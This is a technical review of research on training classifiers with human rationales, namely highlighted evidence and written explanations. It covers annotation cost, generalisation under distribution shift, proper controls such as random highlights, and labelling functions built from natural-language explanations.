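The calculation changes when labels are free, as in this dataset, where they came from the reviewers' own ratings. A project would then have to pay only for the highlights. But adding highlights after labelling is less efficient because the annotator has to read the review again. For three of the four annotators, highlighting an already labelled review took about one and a half times as long as labelling it would have.

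All the accuracy figures above depend on a single annotator. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, therefore collected highlights for 100 reviews from more people and reported results for four annotators in all. They also replaced the contrast examples with a model of how a person highlights. Training maximises, over all reviews,

p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ) · p(rᵢ | xᵢ, yᵢ, θ, φ)

where rᵢ is the highlighting of review i, θ holds the classifier's word weights, and φ describes an annotator's habits, such as a preference for long phrases. The second factor can't attribute a highlight on "great" to a special fondness for that word. It can only make the highlight more likely by raising the weight of "great" in θ, which also changes the classifier.

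With 100 training reviews, highlights raised accuracy from 70–73% to 74–77%, depending on the annotator. With 20 reviews, the gains were 1.4 to 3.2 points. Fitting φ to the annotator who made the highlights usually helped. The original annotator's highlights gave 76% with that person's own φ and 73–74% with someone else's, compared with 71% without highlights. Zaidan and Eisner wrote that the benefit of highlighting had justified the extra time. The 2007 figures seem to support this for partial highlighting and for large training sets, but not clearly for highlighting every review in a small set.

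Highlighting may add less time in other tasks. Zaidan and colleagues considered film reviews close to a worst case, because the annotator marks eight or nine phrases to support one yes-or-no label. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, asked crowdworkers to judge how relevant web pages were to search topics and to give a rationale for each judgement. Over 10,000 judgements, workers with some experience of the task took almost no extra time to give rationales. The researchers mainly wanted to check the quality of the judgements, so the study is better evidence of how much time highlights take than of their value for training.

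People may also prefer giving highlights or explanations to giving labels alone. Hartmann and Sonntag cite several studies in which people giving feedback to a model wanted to provide more than correct labels. One of these, *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014), warns against treating users as oracles who answer endless questions, and finds that they also want to suggest features and demonstrate how the model should behave, according to Krishna's summary for a university course. This is evidence that people are willing to highlight, but they can still be impatient or careless.

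### Highlights in neural networks

The first neural text classifier to use highlights came from Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*. Their network first learns to estimate, for each sentence j, the probability that a person would highlight it as positive evidence (p⁺ⱼ) or negative evidence (p⁻ⱼ). It then represents the document as a weighted sum of its sentence vectors sⱼ and classifies that sum:

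d = Σⱼ max(p⁺ⱼ, p⁻ⱼ) · sⱼ

Sentences that don't resemble highlighted ones therefore have little influence on the label. On the film reviews, with 1,600 for training in each run, accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 87.1% for the best network without highlights and 88.9% for the support vector machine with contrast examples.

The other four tasks involved judging whether reports of clinical trials were at risk of bias, for instance because patients knew which treatment they were getting. These datasets had between 2,706 and 11,512 articles of about 300 sentences each. Networks trained with highlights beat the best network without them by 1.4 to 5.9 points, with the largest gain on the smallest dataset. Zhang and colleagues didn't vary the number of training articles, so we can't tell how many labels the highlights saved. But people who assess trials already record the sentences that support their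 judgement as part of their normal work, so even a gain of 1.4 points is worth having.

*Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports much larger savings. A person highlights "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean and so was bathroom" as a block, while a well-trained classifier attends mainly to a few words in it, such as "cleanest" and "clean". Bao and colleagues trained a network to convert highlights into this kind of attention. It learned from beer reviews, with 30,000 to 43,000 labelled examples for each of three qualities (look, aroma and palate). The highlights on these reviews were machine-made because collecting human ones on that scale was too expensive. They then applied the network to 200 hotel reviews that people had highlighted, and trained a hotel classifier on the labels and the converted attention.

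Trained on 200 highlighted reviews, the classifier was 84.5% accurate on a hotel's location, 90.7% on cleanliness and 89.9% on service. Without highlights, a classifier needed 800, 3,100 and 1,900 labelled reviews, respectively, to match it. If highlighting doubles the time spent on each review, 200 highlighted reviews take as long as 400 labelled ones, so the method saves between 50% and 87% of the annotators' time.

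The highlights account for only part of this result, because the method also used the beer reviews. A classifier that used the same beer reviews and the same 200 hotel labels, but no highlights, reached 80.4%, 87.0% and 87.4%. The highlights therefore added 2.6 to 4.1 points, and only after conversion. When Bao and colleagues trained the attention to match the raw highlights, the changes were +1.7, +0.2 and −1.0 points.

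Unlabelled text can also help a model learn more from a few highlights. In self-training, a teacher model labels new examples, a student model learns from them, and the student becomes the next teacher. In *Self-training with Few-shot Rationalization* (Bhat, Sordoni and Mukherjee, 2021), the teacher predicts highlights as well as labels, and the student gives more weight to the teacher's more confident predictions. The student also learns to reach the same label from the highlighted words alone, and to be as uncertain as possible when those words are missing.

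Bhat and colleagues tested this on five tasks, including film reviews and e-SNLI, with 100 labelled and highlighted examples per class. The average F1 score was 61 for BERT trained on those labels alone, 62 for BERT that also learned to predict the highlights, and 66 for the full method. BERT trained on all the labels scored 77. Most of the 5-point gain came with self-training, which the labels-only model didn't have. Self-training often helps without any highlights, so the highlights contributed at most 5 points.

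### Measuring an explanation by what a student learns

Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, turn the idea of saving labels into a general measure. A teacher, who can be a person or a model, labels some examples and explains the labels. One student model trains on the labels, and another trains on the labels and explanations. The value of the explanations is

A(student with explanations, teacher) − A(student without, teacher)

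where A is the share of new examples on which student and teacher agree. Neither student gets explanations at test time, so an explanation that merely encodes the label earns nothing. Pruthi and colleagues checked this with fake highlights that marked the first tenth of a review if it was positive and the second tenth if it was negative. With 1,000 examples, one student's agreement with its teacher fell from 91.5% to 82.8%.

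They also used the measure to compare two ways of training BERT on the human highlights from the film reviews. One applies an explanation loss to BERT's attention weights, and the other is multi-task learning, in which BERT also predicts the highlights. The table gives the students' accuracy.

| Training reviews | Labels only | Multi-task learning | Attention loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 75.5% | 75.2% | 81.5% |
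| 900 | 79.0% | 80.0% | 83.1% |
| 1,200 | 81.1% | 82.5% | 84.0% |

With the attention loss, 600 highlighted reviews did about as well as 1,200 plain ones. If highlighting doubles the time per review, both sets take equally long to annotate, as with the support vector machine. Multi-task learning didn't help at 600 reviews, probably because the student model first has to learn the second task. This is consistent with Bhat and colleagues, who gained only one point from predicting highlights with a few hundred examples.

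The baseline in this comparison is weak. In 2007, a support vector machine given only which words occurred in each review reached 86.9% with 800 labels and no highlights from the same collection, better than BERT did here with 1,200 highlighted reviews. The test reviews may differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the attention loss was partly making up for a badly trained BERT, so a stronger baseline might have gained less.

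For question answering, the explanations linked phrases in the question to phrases in the passage, such as "mabel" to "Mabel Pines". With 500 examples, a training loss that increased the attention between linked phrases raised the F1 score from 28.9 to 37.3. With 1,500 examples, the score reached 49.6, slightly above the 49.0 of a model trained on 2,500 examples without explanations. So the explanations would save annotator time only if annotating an example with one took less than about 1.7 times as long as annotating it without one.

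### Highlights made by a model

If a model could produce the highlights, they would take no annotator time. *Evaluating Explanations* also reports experiments with a BERT teacher that was 93.5% accurate on film reviews. Seven attribution methods each highlighted the 10% of words it rated most important to the teacher's predictions. A BERT student trained on 1,000 reviews without highlights agreed with the teacher on 91.5% of test reviews. Adding highlights from the teacher's attention weights raised this to 93.9%, above the 92.6% reached with 2,000 reviews and no highlights. Highlights from LIME made no real difference, at 91.3%.

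These figures measure how well the student imitates the teacher, including its mistakes. They also don't show that highlights save labels, because a teacher that can highlight a review can also label it, along with every other available text. In question answering, highlights from a model raised the student's score by 7.9 points with 250 examples and by 2.9 points with 4,000, but gave no benefit with 16,000. When the teacher's labels are nearly free, one can use 16,000 labeled examples instead of adding highlights to a smaller set.

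Machine-made highlights make more sense as an addition to human labels. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that they helped a sentiment classifier as much as human highlights did, which surprised the researchers. If that held generally, 800 labeled reviews with machine-made highlights would match 1,600 without highlights, for half the annotators' work. Human highlights would then be worth collecting mainly on tasks where no available model can find the evidence.

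### Omissions, disagreements and highlights worth learning from

Annotators agree much more on labels than on highlights. In the 2007 study, any two annotators chose the same label for 92–97% of the reviews, but one person marked about 5 phrases per review and another more than 11. Of the phrases marked by the least thorough annotator, 91% overlapped with a phrase that someone else had marked, but only about 40% of the phrases from the two most thorough annotators overlapped with the least thorough annotator's. In four cases, two annotators used the same passage to support opposite labels. One such passage began "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together".

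How much missing highlights matter depends on the training method. Zaidan and colleagues simulated a lazy annotator by randomly deleting some highlights from every review. Accuracy was about the same as when they kept all the highlights on a fraction of the reviews, which had reduced it only slightly. Pruthi and colleagues randomly deleted highlighted words and found that the student's accuracy fell as deletions increased, with a correlation of −0.72. The results probably differ because a contrast example constrains the model only on the phrase it leaves out, so a missing highlight removes a constraint, whereas an attention loss treats every unmarked word as irrelevant, including those whose highlights are missing.

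Human highlights can omit text that a model needs. Carton and colleagues describe a MultiRC passage in which a girl called Mandy likes making pictures of flowers. The question is whether she likes making pictures of baseball, and the human highlight leaves out the flowers. Two models answered incorrectly when given only the highlighted text, but correctly when they selected the text themselves. Bhat and colleagues found a similar gap in e-SNLI, where annotators justified "A lady is lying in bed" by marking "woman" and "nap" in the premise but not the bed.

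When Carton and colleagues discarded highlights from which the model could not predict the correct label from the training data, accuracy fell from 71.2% to 71.0% on MultiRC, from 91.5% to 90.6% on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and from 90.1% to 88.8% on e-SNLI. The model also became worse at predicting the highlights that were kept, possibly because it had fewer to learn from.

Methods that tolerate omissions worked better. Penalising missed words more heavily than extra ones raised accuracy the most across the three datasets. On MultiRC and FEVER, accuracy also improved when the label predictor read the whole text, with each word tagged as important or unimportant, instead of only the selected words. The best combination beat plain BERT by 1.3 points on FEVER (about 76,000 examples) and by more on MultiRC (about 32,000), but its small gain on e-SNLI was not statistically significant.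 Without these changes, the annotators' extra work would have made the classifier worse on MultiRC and e-SNLI, where a select-then-predict model trained on the human highlights was less accurate than plain BERT.

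## Do highlights help a model generalise beyond its training data?

If highlights steer a model away from shortcuts, most of the benefit should appear on new, out-of-distribution data, where the shortcuts fail.

Studies of highlights report three kinds of improvement: model attributions that agree better with what people mark, higher accuracy on familiar data (held-out examples from the same source as the training data), and higher accuracy on new data. A model can improve in the first way without improving in the third, and vice versa, though researchers have often taken better attributions as a sign that a model will be accurate on new data.

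### Random regions worked as well as human ones

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question and picks an answer from a fixed list. It can often guess the answer from the question alone. If most training questions that begin "What sport" have the answer "tennis", a model can do well on them without using the image. In the VQA-CP v2 dataset, each type of question has a different mix of answers in the training and test sets, so a model that guesses this way does worse on the test set. UpDn, a common model that represents an image as a set of regions from an object detector, is 84.0% accurate on the training set and 40.1% accurate on the test set.

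Two methods from 2019 tried to close this gap with regions that people consider important. Both use the sensitivity of an answer a to a region vᵢ, which is the gradient of the answer's probability summed over the region's features d:

S(a, vᵢ) = Σ_d ∂P(a | image, question) / ∂vᵢ_d

HINT, by Selvaraju and colleagues, ranks the regions by how sensitive the correct answer is to them, and penalises the model for each pair that people would rank the other way round. SCR, by Wu and Mooney, only divides the regions into influential and non-influential, and penalises the model if the correct answer is more sensitive to a non-influential region than to an influential one. It also penalises the model if the region that matters most for the correct answer matters even more for a wrong one. The published test accuracies, 46.7% for HINT and 49.5% for SCR, looked like a clear success for human highlights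 on new data.

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether the human regions were responsible. They trained UpDn with both methods on the human importance scores, then repeated the training with three kinds of useless scores. In the first, they reversed the human scores so that training favoured the irrelevant regions. In the second, they gave each region a fixed random score between 0 and 1, and in the third they drew new random scores for every pass through the data. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs.

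| Regions | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (UpDn) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% | 73.9% | 75.9% |
| Reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% | 71.2% | 75.7% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Random, redrawn | 48.1% | 49.2% | 71.9% | 69.6% |

The choice of regions made no significant difference to test accuracy with either method. HINT with human regions and HINT with random regions were both right or both wrong on about 91% of questions, whereas either one agreed with plain UpDn on only 82–84%.

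Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, meaning any constraint that keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely. They argue that the extra loss makes the model rely less on which answers are common in training, which helps because the test set has a different mix of answers. The drop in training accuracy fits this explanation. So do the results on VQA v2, where the mix stays the same, and HINT and SCR with human regions both lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. These models trained only on the examples with human annotations, and fine-tuning on the whole training set gave small improvements instead.

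They then reproduced the gain without using any regions. Their loss adds a term that trains the model to give every possible answer a score of zero, even the correct one:

L = BCE(P, correct answers) + BCE(P, 0)

BCE is the cross-entropy computed separately for each possible answer, and P holds the model's scores. Applying the extra term to a fixed 1% of the training examples gave a test accuracy of 48.9%, about the same as with HINT and SCR.

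Why this works is less clear. If the extra term covers every example and the network fits the combined loss perfectly, an answer that is correct for a share q of similar questions gets a score of q/2 instead of q. Halving every score doesn't change the order of the answers, so the benefit must come from how the term disturbs training. Forgetting is one hypothesis about that disturbance.

The human regions slightly improved the attributions. Shrestha and colleagues measured the share of correct answers that depended most on a region outside the three most relevant ones. This share was lower with human regions than with useless ones, but still 70% for HINT and 80% for SCR.

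### What a sound control must include

At a minimum, researchers need to repeat the training with the same loss but with highlights that carry no information. Shuffling the human highlights within each example is a good way to make these, because it keeps the number of marked parts the same. They also need to retune the weight of the explanation loss, since a weight that suits human highlights may be too high for random ones.

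A method should beat the best model trained on labels alone, including one with ordinary regularisation, as well as a model trained with random highlights. Random highlights aren't a sufficient comparison on their own, because they can pull a model away from good evidence and make it worse than one trained without highlights. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting training accuracy, because a model that has learned to use the right regions shouldn't have to get much worse on its training data to improve on the test set.

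*VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) followed most of this advice. It adds four terms to the label loss. The first trains the model to answer correctly from the highlighted regions alone, and the second trains it to give all answers equal probability when it receives only the other regions. The remaining two penalise attribution to unhighlighted regions and reward similarity between the model's attribution scores and the human ones.

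They tested it on three datasets, including CLEVR-XAI, whose scenes are computer-generated, so the relevant objects are known exactly. To create a shift, they grouped questions by their first few words and split each group 80–20 between familiar and new data, choosing at random which side got the larger share. The table shows accuracy with UpDn.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI, familiar | CLEVR-XAI, new | GQA (photographs), familiar | GQA, new |
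| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 71.4% | 36.8% | 51.8% | 31.8% |
| Labels, random regions hidden | 71.7% | 39.1% | 51.6% | 31.7% |
| HINT | 71.3% | 38.0% | 51.4% | 32.0% |
| SCR | 71.5% | 37.3% | 51.5% | 31.6% |
| VisFIS | 72.8% | 43.8% | 54.8% | 34.9% |
| VisFIS, random highlights | 69.7% | 33.3% | 49.8% | 29.9% |

The content of the highlights clearly matters for generalisation. On new CLEVR-XAI questions, human highlights beat random ones by 10.5 points, but this gap overstates the value of human highlights because random ones made the model worse. Against a fairer baseline, hiding random regions during training, the gain was 4.7 points. With LXMERT, a stronger pretrained model, VisFIS gained 1.1 points on new data over label-only training. HINT and SCR improved UpDn little or not at all, even with human-highlighted regions.

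Part of the apparent benefit of highlights came from regularisation. Training on the highlighted regions alone, without the other three terms, added 4.1 points on new CLEVR-XAI questions. Training on random subsets of regions added 2.3 points, more than half as much.

VisFIS was the most accurate model on new data, but its attributions agreed less with the human highlights than the label-only model's did. Ying and colleagues measured agreement by rank correlation, which was 0.23 for VisFIS and 0.29 for the label-only model. Using only the term that rewards similar attributions raised the correlation to 0.37, but accuracy on new data was then 41.6%, lower than with the full method.

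Ying and colleagues' comparison of individual predictions suggests why. They also tested how faithful each attribution was by keeping or removing the regions it ranked highest. Among the most faithful attributions, the model answered correctly about 90% of the time when the attribution agreed best with people, and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. Among unfaithful attributions, agreement with people had almost no relation to accuracy. These are correlations, so they don't prove that better attributions caused the correct answers.

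They also checked whether tests of a model's reliance on the highlighted regions could predict its accuracy on new data. Across their UpDn models, accuracy on familiar data alone had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on new data, and adding three such tests did not raise the correlation (0.85). Researchers therefore still have to measure a model's accuracy on new data directly.

### Natural language inference and sentiment

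The best-controlled result for text comes from Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*. They trained BERT on about 550,000 e-SNLI pairs with an explanation loss on its attention. This loss is the squared difference between the attention in BERT's last layer and a target that divides attention equally among the words an annotator highlighted or used in the written explanation. They supervised each of that layer's 12 attention heads separately, then the best three together.

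The new data came from several collections. SNLI-hard contains the SNLI test pairs that a model gets wrong when given only the hypothesis. MNLI has sentence pairs from other kinds of text, and HANS has pairs on which simple rules about word order and overlap fail. People wrote the ANLI pairs to be difficult for models. The figures are averages over 25 runs, except those for shuffled highlights, for which the number of runs isn't clear.

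| Test data | Labels only | Human highlights | Shuffled highlights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNLI (familiar) | 89.8% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| SNLI-hard | 79.4% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| MNLI | 72.4% | 73.3% | 71.4% |
| HANS | 56.8% | 58.4% | – |
| ANLI | 31.8% | 31.4% | – |

The gains from highlights are small but mostly reliable, and they are larger on SNLI-hard and MNLI than on data similar to the training set. The gain on HANS is less certain, because it isn't significant after a correction for testing on seven datasets. BERT did worse with shuffled highlights than with labels alone, so regularisation can't explain the improvement.

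Supervising all 12 heads raised the share of attention on the premise from about 23% to 51%, but this increase isn't enough to explain the gains on pairs that a model can't solve from the hypothesis alone. In the control, Stacey and colleagues shuffled the premise and hypothesis separately, so the shuffled targets gave each sentence the same share of attention as the human ones. Models trained on the shuffled targets did worse than those trained on the human ones, so the gains must depend on which words get the attention.

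Accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on new data can also change independently. When Stacey and colleagues adapted an attention loss from Pruthi and colleagues, which supervises the average of all attention heads, the gain on SNLI was only about half as large, but the gain on MNLI was the same. A much larger system that writes explanations before predicting the label gained 1.0 points on SNLI and lost 0.9 on MNLI. DeBERTa, a stronger pretrained model, gained only 0.1 points on SNLI from highlights.

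In *ER-Test*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) report much larger improvements on new data. They trained a transformer on short film reviews from the SST dataset and tested it on Amazon product reviews, Yelp restaurant reviews and the long film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had highlighted. They compared three ways of computing attributions and six ways of measuring their distance from the highlights. The table gives the results for the mean absolute difference, which worked best overall on sentiment.

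| Training | SST (familiar) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 94.2% | 90.7% | 92.1% | 89.8% |
| Human highlights, gradient-based loss | 94.1% | 92.0% | 94.6% | 95.5% |
| Human highlights, attention loss | 93.9% | 92.2% | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| Word-list highlights, gradient-based loss | 94.5% | 92.0% | 94.1% | 95.8% |

Joshi and colleagues found a benefit on contrast sets that an ordinary test set would not have shown. A contrast set contains examples that someone has edited slightly to change their meaning. With the gradient-based loss, the model got both the original and every edited version right for 81.5% of film reviews, up from 73.9%.

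These figures are tentative because they are averages of only three runs, and the label-only runs varied a lot on the long film reviews, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points, compared with 1.3 for the gradient-based loss. Highlights may have helped mainly by preventing an occasional bad run. The attribution method also mattered. With attributions from a separately learned extractor and a different distance, accuracy on the long film reviews fell to 74.7%.

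In natural language inference, the best F1 score on MNLI was 55.3, up from 46.2 with labels only. Stacey and colleagues' BERT, also trained on SNLI pairs, reached 72.4% accuracy on MNLI without highlights. F1 and accuracy differ slightly, but not enough to explain this gap, so much of the nine-point gain may depend on a weak starting point. On the edited pairs, most gradient-based losses raised accuracy from 44% to about 52%, but the share of cases in which the model got every version right stayed near 17%.

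The table compares training with highlights to label-only training, so it can't show whether any difference in accuracy comes from the information in the highlights or from regularisation. Varying the number of highlighted examples doesn't settle this either. Accuracy on the long film reviews was 92.4% with highlights on a random 5% of the training examples, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with half and 95.5% with all of them. If the information in the highlights were the main cause, accuracy should rise more steadily.

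Joshi and colleagues highlighted every word that appeared in two existing lists of sentiment words, instead of asking people to highlight reviews. Models trained with these highlights did about as well on other datasets as models trained with human highlights. But on artificial sentences that test specific abilities, such as handling negation or typing errors, only one of the models with word-list highlights had a lower average failure rate than label-only training. A word list marks "great" as important in every review, even when "not" appears three words earlier.

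Joshi and colleagues also timed annotators and concluded that 30 minutes of highlighting (16 examples) improved accuracy on new datasets about as much as 24 hours of labelling (615 examples). The result is much less impressive on the contrast sets, where neither made a noticeable difference. The share of reviews for which the model classified every version correctly was 71.8% before any extra annotation, 72.2% after the half hour of highlighting and 71.6% after the day of labelling. After 48 hours, it was 77.1% with labelling alone and 78.7% with labelling and highlights.

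### When the shortcut is known

Highlights are most effective when someone knows the shortcut and can mark it. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues compared six correction methods in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022), using the digit and clothing images with decoy squares and ISIC19, a set of skin-lesion photographs. They also scored how strongly different attribution methods pointed to the misleading region. The last column below shows the Grad-CAM scores, where lower is better.

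| Method | Clothing with decoys, accuracy | Skin lesions, accuracy | Skin lesions, misleading attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | 58.3% | 88.4% | 35.2% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 89.4% | 88.1% | 27.4% |
| Influence-function penalty | 87.6% | 80.3% | 28.5% |
| Counterexamples | 87.7% | 87.5% | 36.6% |
| Grad-CAM penalty | 78.6% | 88.4% | 0.9% |
| CDEP | 76.7% | 87.9% | 5.4% |
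| HINT | 58.2% | 87.7% | 22.0% |

Without decoys, a network trained on the clothing images reached 89.1%, so the input-gradient penalty removed essentially all the damage, while HINT removed none. HINT rewards attention to the right region, which a network can learn while still using the decoy, whereas the other methods directly penalise or disrupt use of the decoy. HINT's failure is also a rough control, since it shows that adding a loss on the attributions isn't enough by itself to solve the problem. But on the digit images, where the decoys did less damage, HINT raised accuracy from 78.9% to 96.6%.

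On the skin lesions, the Grad-CAM penalty almost eliminated attribution to the misleading regions but did not change accuracy. Friedrich and colleagues had no version of these data without those regions. If the regions also predict the label in the test photographs, ignoring them can't be expected to raise accuracy there, so this result doesn't show how the corrected models would do on new patients.

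The attribution scores also depend on the method used to compute them. On the digit images, the input-gradient penalty reduced misleading attribution from 23.1% to 0.0% when measured with input gradients, but only from 59.8% to 32.1% when measured with LIME. Evaluations should therefore include at least one attribution measure that training didn't optimise.

### Recent results on images

Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, try to make it harder for a model to satisfy the attribution loss without changing its decision. Since predictions depend only on the differences between logits, a map for the correct class alone can mislead. In networks they trained, the correct-class map pointed to the edges of the image, but subtracting the wrong-class map often revealed the real subject. One of their losses therefore compares the human highlight with the difference between the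 two maps. Another matches the correct-class map to the highlight and the wrong-class map to the highlight's inverse. A third, contrast salience, also matches the correct-class map to the highlight, but trains the wrong-class map to be the inverse of the correct-class map.

They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The test X-rays were the same kind of data as the training set. For irises, they trained without one type of attack, such as printed photographs or textured contact lenses, and then tested on that type. For faces, most of the test images came from generators that the model had not seen in training.

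| Training | Chest X-rays (familiar) | Iris attacks (new) | Synthetic faces (mostly new) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct-class map only | 0.866 | 0.786 | 0.602 |
| Difference between maps | 0.857 | 0.770 | 0.651 |
| Both maps | 0.856 | 0.752 | 0.651 |
| Contrast salience | 0.855 | 0.790 | 0.609 |

None of the new losses helped on familiar data, and only contrast salience improved results on both kinds of new data. Its gain on irises was 0.004, with a standard deviation of about 0.09, although it did better on all seven attack types. The gains on faces were larger, but a score of 0.651 is still poor for a detector. All four rows use human highlights, so they compare ways of using highlights and don't test whether highlights beat labels alone.

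*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text and often write out their reasoning first. The method computes a saliency map of how image regions contribute to the answer through the written reasoning. The reward is the share of the map inside a human-drawn box, plus rewards for a correct answer and the right format. For each question the model writes eight responses, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Because the map only helps to score finished responses, it doesn't have to be differentiable, unlike the attributions in an explanation loss.

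After a seven-billion-parameter model was trained with a saliency reward on about 8,000 questions with boxes, its most salient point fell inside the box 38.6% of the time, up from 24.5%. The same training without the saliency reward reached 32.6%, so more than half of the improvement didn't need the boxes. The saliency reward added 1.5 points to average accuracy on nine benchmarks, most of them unrelated to the training questions. These benchmarks test general ability and aren't designed to make a particular shortcut fail.

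A version that received only the saliency reward, with no check on whether its answers were correct, scored 0.6 points below the full method and above the version rewarded for correct answers and format alone. The boxes may teach the model something valuable, but testing this would require a run with random boxes, which the comparisons between rewards don't include.

Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAMAL*, come closer to such a control, apparently without intending to. Their loss uses segmentation masks, which outline the object in each image exactly:

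L = L_label + λ · (β − α)

Here α is the average Grad-CAM attention inside the mask and β the average outside it. The researchers trained six networks on breast ultrasounds, pets and flowers, and compared CAMAL with label-only training and with supervision from rough regions produced by CLIP, a pretrained image-and-text model. The attention and the object shared 34–81% of their combined area with the masks, but only 2–13% with the CLIP regions. CAMAL's attention was also more faithful. When the researchers removed the pixels with the most attention, the model's confidence fell much faster than with CLIP regions.

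Accuracy improved far less than attention. Averaged over the 18 combinations of network and dataset, CAMAL scored 88.8%, compared with 85.6% for labels alone. In separate runs, CAMAL scored 88.7%, compared with 87.5% for training with the CLIP regions. So training with regions that barely matched the object was enough to get most of the gain over labels alone. The CLIP regions may still carry some information, which makes them a weaker control than random regions. All of these tests used data similar to the training data, so they don't show whether better attention would improve accuracy on data that differs from it.

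The remaining advantage of accurate masks came entirely from two of the six networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt. For the other four, the rough regions gave slightly higher accuracy on average.

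## How can written explanations label data or supply features for a classifier?

A written explanation can state conditions that a highlight can't express, such as that a sentence lacks the word "married" or that two names are fewer than eight words apart. A program can then check these conditions on any amount of unlabelled text. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in a system called BabbleLabble, which turns each explanation into a labelling function. This is a small rule that assigns provisional labels to unlabelled examples.

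### From a sentence to a set of rules

One task is to decide whether a sentence from a news article suggests that two people in it are married. An annotator reads that Joan Ridsdale got a large tax bill when "her husband Gordon died", labels the pair as married and writes: "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2."

A semantic parser, a program that translates sentences into code, turns the explanation into a function that returns 1 (married), −1 (not married) or 0 (no label). The parser has about 200 hand-written templates for conditions such as word order, distance and counts, and it skips words it doesn't recognise. It produces a function for every possible interpretation. For example, if someone writes that "his wife" comes right before a name, "right" could mean "immediately" or "to the right".

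Most of these functions are wrong. For the marriage task, 30 explanations produced 156 functions, of which 10% were correct. A filter discards any function that mislabels the example its explanation came from, which removes the "to the right" reading. Other filters discard functions that give every example the same label or duplicate another function. The system then keeps only the most specific function from each explanation. For the marriage task, 19 functions remained, and 84% of them were correct.

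Hancock and colleagues measured the results with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true cases the model finds). Removing the filters lowered the average F1 over three tasks from 46.6 to 31.2. Replacing the parser's output with perfect translations made by hand raised the average only from 46.6 to 46.8.

One reason is that people's explanations aren't the best possible rules. An annotator wrote that two people are married if "husband" comes right before person 1. Translated correctly, this rule was accurate 13.6% of the time, while the same rule with person 2 in place of person 1 was accurate 66.2% of the time. The researchers could find a better rule by changing one condition in a correct translation 57% of the time.

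### Combining functions that disagree

Suppose the unlabelled text includes "Actress Ann Lee arrived with her husband Tom Reed and the director Paul Shaw", and the question is whether Lee and Reed are married. One function returns yes because "her husband" is close to the second name. Another returns no because the sentence mentions more than two people and contains the word "actress". A third returns no because the surnames differ, so a simple majority vote would give the wrong label.

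BabbleLabble instead gives more weight to functions that it estimates to be more accurate. In its model, a function with accuracy a gets the weight log(a/(1 − a)), and the weighted votes add up to the log-odds of a positive label. If the three accuracies are 90%, 60% and 65%, the sum is

2.20 − 0.41 − 0.62 = 1.17

which gives a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1.17)), or 0.76, that Lee and Reed are married.

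The system has no correct labels, so it estimates the functions' accuracies from how often they agree. If two functions make their errors independently, they agree on a share (1 + c₁c₂)/2 of the examples where both vote, where c = 2a − 1 and a is a function's accuracy. Suppose the first function agrees with the second on 58% of examples and with the third on 62%, and the second and third agree on 53%. Then c₁c₂ = 0.16, c₁c₃ = 0.24 and c₂c₃ = 0.06, so c₁² = 0.16 × 0.24/0.06 = 0.64. If the first function is better than chance, c₁ is 0.8 and its accuracy is 90%. BabbleLabble gets its estimates by using gradient descent to search for the weights that make the observed votes most probable.

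This fails when labelling functions share the same mistake, because their agreement then looks like accuracy. It helps to use functions that draw on different kinds of evidence. *SALUS* (2026) uses labelling functions to find wrong answers in benchmarks of database queries. Its functions from different categories of evidence had an average correlation of only 0.08.

The last step is to train an ordinary classifier on the estimated probabilities. Hancock and colleagues used logistic regression, which did better on average than a neural network. The classifier can learn cues that no annotator mentioned. In a task about chemicals that cause diseases, it gave a high weight to the phrase "could produce a" between the names of the chemical and the disease. The classifier's average F1 was 4.3 points higher than the combined votes achieved.

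### What 30 explanations were worth

The third task was to decide whether a kinase, a type of enzyme, affects a protein. The table compares a classifier trained using 30 explanations with the same kind of classifier trained on plain labels.

| Task | F1, 30 labels | F1, 30 explanations | Labels needed to match | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marriage | 15.5 | 50.1 | 3,000–10,000 | 50–167 times |
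| Chemical and disease | 32.1 | 42.3 | 1,000–3,000 | 17–50 times |
| Kinase and protein | 39.3 | 47.3 | 150–300 | 2.5–5 times |

Hancock and colleagues describe this as training a classifier 5 to 100 times faster. Those factors compare the number of explanations with the number of labels, but 30 explanations took about as long as 60 labels. The last column of the table accounts for the extra time per explanation.

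The savings are still large, but they leave out some of the human work. Both methods used between 773 and 2,796 labelled examples per task to choose training settings, far more than 30. For the disease task, the explanations were translations of Python rules from an earlier study, so nobody measured the time needed to write them from scratch. Plain labels also give better results once there are enough of them. With 10,000 labels, F1 on the marriage task was 55.0.

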